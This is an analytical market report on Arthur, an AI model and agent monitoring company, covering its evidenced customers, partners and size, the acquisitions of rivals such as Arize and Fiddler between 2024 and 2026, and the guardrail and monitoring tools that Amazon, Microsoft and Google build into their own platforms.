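Humana is the best-documented customer because one of its own employees described the work at a conference in May 2021. A Humana team had set up monitoring for bias and performance problems with Arthur's help, according to Swapcard's *Operationalizing AI Fairness in Healthcare* (2021). Humana then had more than 300 models in use, but Arthur may have monitored only some of them. Fast Company Middle East later reported on Humana's use of Arthur. Metacast's *Adam Wenchel, Arthur founder and CEO, discusses evaluating AI model performance* (2024) names Plaid, a financial technology company, as another customer.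 The source is a set of notes for an interview with Wenchel, so Plaid's name may well have come from Arthur.

For the other named customers, the evidence comes mainly from Arthur. The security company Expel used Arthur to monitor the models that score security alerts. Arthur says Expel halved the engineering time it spent on monitoring individual models and cut the response time of an API from 7.74 to 3.85 seconds. The claim about engineering time is uncertain because Arthur publishes two versions of the same Expel quotation. The case study's version says Arthur has reduced Expel's maintenance workload by about 50%, while the home page's version is a forecast that Arthur "will drop" the workload by 50%.

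Arthur's home page puts this quotation and another after the name of The Philadelphia Inquirer, so a reader could easily credit both to the newspaper. The second matches one in Arthur's case study of Axios. Arthur presents the Inquirer as a customer, but neither quotation is evidence of how the newspaper uses the product.

Axios is poor evidence for Arthur's current agent business. Arthur describes the customer as the media company, but the one employee it names, Priyanka Oberoi, worked at Axios HQ, a related business that sells communications software. She credited Arthur with helping her team to standardise its evaluation of language models (Arthur). In a case study for Monte Carlo, another vendor, Segner reports that the newsroom chose Monte Carlo to monitor its agents and was already using it for data and model predictions. The newsroom may have used both products, or moved from one to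 the other.

Upsolve AI is Arthur's supplier as well as its customer, so each company has a commercial reason to praise the other. Upsolve publishes a case study of how its technology supports Arthur's monitoring on customers' premises.

| Customer | Who names it | Date | Use described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humana | Its own speaker, the press | 2021 onwards | Bias and performance of predictive models |
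| Plaid | Podcast notes | 2024 | None |
| Expel | Arthur | By 2025 | Drift, accuracy and alerts for predictive models |
| Axios and Axios HQ | Arthur | Undated | Content models, language-model evaluation |
| Upsolve | Arthur | 2025 | Tracing and evaluating an agent |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Arthur | November 2026 | None |
| "Fortune 500s" | Arthur, without names | November 2026 | None |

Only Upsolve's case involves agents, and Upsolve used Arthur to improve an agent it had built. None of these accounts describes a company using Arthur to find unregistered agents, which is now Arthur's leading offer. Humana is a Fortune 500 company, so Arthur's claim about Fortune 500 customers has been true of at least one, but Arthur doesn't say how many it has. Arthur's older *Observability* page quotes an unnamed customer on "preventative care models" and the effect on "members", which also fits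 Humana.

### Partners

Arthur's main partners are cloud providers that help it reach buyers. In 2025 it joined a new section of AWS Marketplace for agents and tools (Arthur), and on 7 January 2026 Arthur (2026) announced that its agent platform was available on Google Cloud Marketplace. A company can buy Arthur there through its existing Google contract and count the price towards spending it has already promised Google. In a statement published by Arthur, Dai Vu, who manages the marketplace business at Google Cloud, said the listing would help customers deploy the product, but he did not say that Google used it.

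The Engine runs beside AWS customers' own applications, and only anonymised metrics go to the central dashboards, according to Arthur's *The First Agent Discovery & Governance Platform for AWS*. Arthur also connects to Microsoft's agent tools, but this is only an integration, like the one with Splunk. The University of Maryland's computer science department carries Arthur's partner listing, *The AI Delivery Engine*. Wenchel and Dickerson both had ties to the university when they founded Arthur.

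### How large is Arthur?

Arthur is probably still a small company. It had 55 employees at the time of its 2022 funding round, and an undated Upsolve AI profile written after that round puts its staff at 11 to 50. Staff bands are often out of date, but this one gives no sign of growth. Arthur does not appear to have announced any funding since 2022, and Cankurt's profile from February 2026 still lists that year's round as the latest.

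Arthur's usage figures are hard to interpret. The company says it monitored more than 1 billion tokens in 2025, but on its page comparing itself with Arize, it claims more than 1 billion a month. If a chatbot conversation uses 2,000 tokens, the first figure equals about 1,400 conversations a day across all customers, and the second about 17,000. Even 17,000 is modest for a supplier to Fortune 500 companies, and agents can use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

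Other figures deserve less weight. On its comparison page, Arthur also claims more than $10 million in savings from higher productivity, but doesn't say which customers saved the money or how the savings were measured. Its 2025 page for machine-learning teams promises 85% fewer model failures without citing a source, and still contains template text about how to price a home for sale. Arthur has not disclosed its revenue, its number of paying customers or how many of them renew.

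Analysts treat Arthur as part of the market, but their listings give little indication of its rank. Verdantix describes it as an enterprise AI governance platform that customers can run as a hosted service, on their own premises or as a mix of the two. Frontier's November 2026 guide covers 46 vendor families and offers, including Arthur and much larger companies such as IBM and Microsoft. Gartner, which advises companies on buying technology, expects an AI governance platform to keep a registry of AI systems and handle approvals. It treats model observability, agent discovery and prompt-injection checks as separate tools that such a platform might connect to. By that definition, much of what Arthur sells is an add-on to a governance platform, and a customer that already has a platform from another vendor may want only the add-ons from Arthur.

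## 2024 to 2026: Rivals are bought and cloud providers add their own tools

Between August 2024 and November 2026, while Arthur was moving to agents, larger companies bought or agreed to buy three of its five early rivals, and Apple hired the founders of a fourth. Only Credo AI still appears to be independent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also built monitoring and guardrails into their own AI platforms, so many potential customers already have some version of what Arthur sells.

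### Robust Intelligence and WhyLabs

Robust Intelligence, which tested models with hostile inputs and sold a firewall for prompts and replies, was the first rival to be bought. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, announced the purchase in August 2024 and completed it on 24 September, without disclosing the price. SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* reported that the start-up had raised $44 million between 2019 and 2021 and that Cisco was already an investor.

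Cisco said in *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) that it wanted to build the start-up's checks into the networking and security products that carry its customers' data. This avoids a weakness of guardrails like Arthur's, which protect only the applications that developers have connected to them. A check in the network can cover an application whose developers never thought about prompt injection, as long as the traffic crosses that network and the equipment can decrypt it.

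Cisco launched AI Defense in January 2025. Like Robust Intelligence's software, it tests models for weaknesses and checks prompts and replies while they are in use. Staff from the Robust Intelligence purchase joined a new AI security team, Foundation AI, according to Cisco. In 2026 Cisco extended AI Defense to the tools that agents use.

WhyLabs, which monitored statistical profiles of customers' data, stopped selling its product. WhyLabs (2025) released its whole platform as open source on 23 January 2025 and kept the hosted service running for existing customers until 9 March. That gave them 45 days to switch to another supplier or run the software themselves. The platform's Apache 2 licence lets anyone use it for free, but some dashboards rely on Highcharts, a charting library with its own licence.

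The press reported that Apple had acquired WhyLabs. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition* found all four founders working at Apple, though neither company answered GeekWire's questions. "Acquired" may be too strong a word, since *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators* (Boyce, 2025) described a deal to hire WhyLabs employees, whereas the TrueMeeting deal covered assets as well as staff. Apple probably wanted the people more than the product, which would explain why WhyLabs could give the product away. The price is not public.

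### Arize

Dynatrace, whose software monitors applications and the servers they run on, agreed on 13 August 2026 to buy Arize for $915 million. About $815 million was cash, and the rest was share awards for Arize employees who joined Dynatrace. *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported on 2 October that the deal had closed. Dynatrace (2026) said that companies evaluate AI in one set of tools and run the software beneath it in another, with no shared system connecting the two. When answers get worse, the cause could be anywhere from the prompt to the servers.

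The price looks very high for Arize's sales. Dynatrace did not disclose Arize's revenue, but it expected the deal to add about two percentage points to growth in its own annual recurring revenue in the year to March 2027. Dynatrace's recurring revenue was roughly $2 billion, so Arize would add roughly $40 million, and the price would be about 23 times that. Dynatrace also expected its operating margin to fall by 1.75 points. A break-even business of Arize's size would lower it by well under one point, so Arize was probably losing money. Dynatrace was paying for growth, and it cited a projection that the AI observability market would exceed $10 billion by 2030.

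Arize's two founders moved to Dynatrace, where Jason Lopatecki was to keep leading the team. Arize's main products are Phoenix, a free evaluation and tracing tool, and Arize AX, a paid managed service. *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations* (Weston, 2026) quotes co-founder Aparna Dhinakaran as saying that more than 4,000 enterprises use Phoenix. Most of them may never pay, but Dynatrace expects developers who already trust Phoenix to bring it into companies that later buy the rest of Dynatrace's software.

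### Fiddler

On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler and a smaller start-up, Dreadnode. It did not disclose the terms. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the price was $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode.

CrowdStrike expects to complete both purchases, including that of Fiddler, in the quarter that ends on 31 January 2027, according to *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026). It had not announced completion of either by early December. Fiddler's software will become Falcon Observe, part of CrowdStrike's Falcon platform, in the same quarter. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called it a "flight recorder" for agents, meaning that a company could use it to show a regulator or its board what an agent did and why.

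Dreadnode tests models and agents before release with more than 100 kinds of attack, much as Robust Intelligence did. CrowdStrike had already agreed in September 2025 to buy Pangea, another AI security firm, for a reported $260 million, on the same day Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera (SecurityWeek (2025)).

### Why two kinds of company are buying

Observability companies want to connect the quality of an AI system's answers to the performance of the software around it. Suppose the clothing shop's chatbot starts telling customers that it can't find their orders. A trace shows that the call to the order database returned nothing, and the shop's server monitoring shows that the database was overloaded at the time. Neither record alone links the wrong answers to the overload, but an engineer who sees them together can find the cause in minutes. Dynatrace gives similar examples, such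 as overloaded graphics chips or a changed data source, and also wants to show what each failure cost the business.

In Dynatrace's survey *State of SRE Platform Engineering 2026* (2026), 67% of site reliability engineers, who keep software services running, named AI model monitoring as their top use case. Dynatrace used the survey to justify buying Arize, so it is weak evidence of how much customers will spend.

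Security companies want to detect dangerous AI agents and stop them. An agent can do harm while using a valid password and only approved tools, so conventional security software is unlikely to flag it. Alongside its purchases of Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch". Administrators can use it to shut an agent down, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting, according to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*.

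CrowdStrike's plans overlap with most of what Arthur now offers. Its Falcon Guardian product maps the agents in a company's systems, as Arthur's discovery does. Fiddler will add traces, evaluations and guardrails. CrowdStrike is also adding a feature that, like Arthur's behavioural alerts, learns each agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. CrowdStrike can then stop the agent, whereas Arthur's customers have to do that themselves. According to 24/7 Wall St., Kurtz told investors that Falcon Guardian had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in its first year. Arthur has raised less than that since it was founded.

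CrowdStrike is buying a direct rival of Arthur, but it probably won't stop accepting Arthur's alerts in Falcon. CrowdStrike sells a system for collecting security data from many suppliers, and it is recruiting outside partners such as Databricks to supply more. The greater danger for Arthur is that customers who read its alerts in Falcon will eventually buy Falcon Observe and drop Arthur. Arthur sends findings to Datadog and Splunk too, and the same could happen there, because Datadog sells its own monitoring for language models and Cisco also owns Splunk.

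### Credo AI

Credo AI raised $21 million in July 2024, bringing its total to about $41 million. It does not appear to have announced a sale of the company since, and it was still in Frontier's buyer's guide in November 2026. By Gartner's definition, Credo AI sells a governance platform, while much of Arthur's product is an add-on.

Credo AI is therefore less exposed than Arthur to competition from Dynatrace and CrowdStrike, which sell mainly to engineers and security teams. Those teams do not usually decide whether a lending model complies with the law. But larger companies such as IBM and Microsoft do sell governance software, and Credo AI has raised even less money than Arthur.

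### What the cloud providers include

Built-in tools are the monitoring, guardrail and evaluation features that a cloud provider includes in its own AI platform. Providers often rename these tools, so the table gives the names they became known by.

| Provider | Predictive models | Guardrails | Evaluation | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | SageMaker Model Monitor | Bedrock Guardrails | Bedrock Evaluations | AgentCore |
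| Microsoft | Azure Machine Learning monitoring | Azure AI Content Safety | Foundry evaluations | Foundry tracing, Agent 365 |
| Google | Vertex AI Model Monitoring | Model Armor | Gen AI evaluation service | Agent Engine tracing |

Arthur has faced competition from cloud providers from the start. Amazon introduced Model Monitor, which alerts users to drift as Arthur's first product did, in December 2019, the month Arthur launched. Arthur, Arize and Fiddler all found customers and investors anyway, so a built-in tool does not necessarily eliminate the market for a separate one.

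Amazon's guardrails check for harmful content, prompt injection, forbidden topics, personal data, and claims that the supplied documents don't support. They can also replace a bad reply with a standard refusal or mask a card number, which customers using Arthur's Engine would have to write their own code to do. Microsoft's guardrails check for injected instructions in the user's message and in documents the model reads. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and replies for similar risks. For evaluation, all three providers let customers use a language model to score outputs against criteria they set.

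Tools for overseeing agents are newer. Amazon's AgentCore records traces, and in December 2025 the company announced rules that check an agent's tool calls before they run. A shop could use one to refuse any refund above $100. The rule runs outside the agent, so it would still block a larger refund if a prompt injection manipulated the agent.

Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025. It includes a registry of a company's agents, which can cover agents built with other suppliers' tools and agents that staff started without approval. A month later, Arthur called its own product for discovering agents the industry's first. The idea was not new, but Arthur may have reached general sale earlier, since Agent 365 was then open only to early-access customers.

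### Built-in tools or a separate product?

The built-in tools have a price advantage. At the rates Amazon set in December 2024, its filter for harmful content and prompt injection costs 15 cents per thousand blocks of up to 1,000 characters. If the shop's chatbot answers 100,000 short questions with short replies, filtering both costs $30. Checking the replies against the returns policy costs about $60 more if each check includes 5,000 characters of policy. In Arthur's own tests, a comparable check cost between about $100 and $10,900 per 100,000 replies, depending on the judge model and the text. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. But Amazon cut the price of its content filter by 80% in December 2024, and a start-up would struggle to match another cut that large.

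Arthur's Engine is free, though its users pay for the machines it runs on and for any calls to a judge model. Staff time matters more than these costs. A team that already uses Amazon's platform can switch on a guardrail under its existing contract and permissions. Adding a separate supplier usually requires a security review, a new contract and someone to maintain the connection.

Separate products are more useful to a company that uses several clouds. Amazon's and Google's built-in guardrails can also check text from models hosted elsewhere, so they are less limited than competitors suggest. But a bank that ran agents on all three clouds and used each cloud's own tools would still have three sets of logs and three definitions of an unsupported claim. If one agent scored 92% and another 88%, the bank couldn't tell whether the first agent was better or had an easier test. A separate product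 can give every agent the same test.

Arthur's rivals can make this argument just as well, even under their new owners. Dynatrace describes Arize as working with every major AI framework and model provider, and Fiddler works with agents built on Amazon's and Google's tools. Dynatrace and CrowdStrike have customers on all the big clouds, so they have good reason to keep the products working across all of them.

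A separate supplier also has less stake in the result of an evaluation. Google and Microsoft sell both models and the tools that score them. There seems to be no public evidence that either has skewed a score, and customers can choose their own test questions. The companies are more likely to neglect these tools, because a cloud provider gains little from showing customers that a rival's cheaper model would do. Arthur has its own interests, since it sells through Amazon's and Google's marketplaces and earns more when companies worry about rogue agents. Buying from a separate supplier is also not the same as getting an independent audit, because the customer still chooses the tests and sets the pass mark.

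A company that runs a few agents on one cloud should probably start with the built-in tools and pay for a separate product only after finding something those tools miss. The case for a separate product is much stronger for a bank with several clouds, its own data centres and a regulator that wants comparable records from all of them.

### Two readings of Arthur's independence

Arthur can present itself as neutral because it is independent. It doesn't sell models or cloud computing, so it can advise a customer to move work to a cheaper model without losing revenue. It also has no wider security or monitoring suite to promote. As larger companies buy its rivals, customers who don't want to buy more from Dynatrace, CrowdStrike or Cisco have fewer alternatives, and some may choose Arthur.

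Arthur seems to be competing for each customer with far less money and a much smaller sales force than its larger rivals. 24/7 Wall St. reported quarterly revenue of $1.58 billion for CrowdStrike, which means CrowdStrike takes in more every four days than the $60.3 million Arthur has raised since 2018. CrowdStrike and Dynatrace can also add agent monitoring to their existing contracts with thousands of companies. Arthur's marketplace listings make it easier to buy, but they give Amazon and Google staff little reason to recommend it over their own companies' tools.

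More evidence supports the second reading. Neutrality matters most in competing with the cloud providers, and Arize and Fiddler can still offer much of it with a large company behind them. Arthur may also lose its neutrality if another company buys it. For customers who depend on Arthur, a bigger concern than an acquisition is a closure like WhyLabs', which ended the hosted service within weeks. Arthur's open-source Engine offers some protection because customers could keep running it, but they would lose the paid platform and have to maintain the code themselves.

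| Company | Owner in December 2026 | Main buyer | Strongest function | Still sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | Independent, backed by investors | Security and governance teams | Evaluation and guardrails on the customer's own systems | Yes |
| Fiddler | Independent until the CrowdStrike deal closes | Engineers, then security teams | Explanations and fast guardrails | Yes, soon as Falcon Observe |
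| Arize | Dynatrace | AI engineers | Tracing and evaluation | Yes |
| WhyLabs | Closed, founders at Apple | Data and AI engineers | Monitoring without moving raw data | No, but the code is free |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Security teams | Testing against attacks | Only as part of Cisco's products |
| Credo AI | Apparently independent | Compliance teams | Policies, risk assessments and approvals | Yes |
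| Amazon | Itself | Its cloud customers | Guardrails and rules for tool calls | Yes |
| Microsoft | Itself | Its cloud and office-software customers | Registry of agents | Yes |
| Google | Itself | Its cloud customers | Evaluation and prompt screening | Yes |
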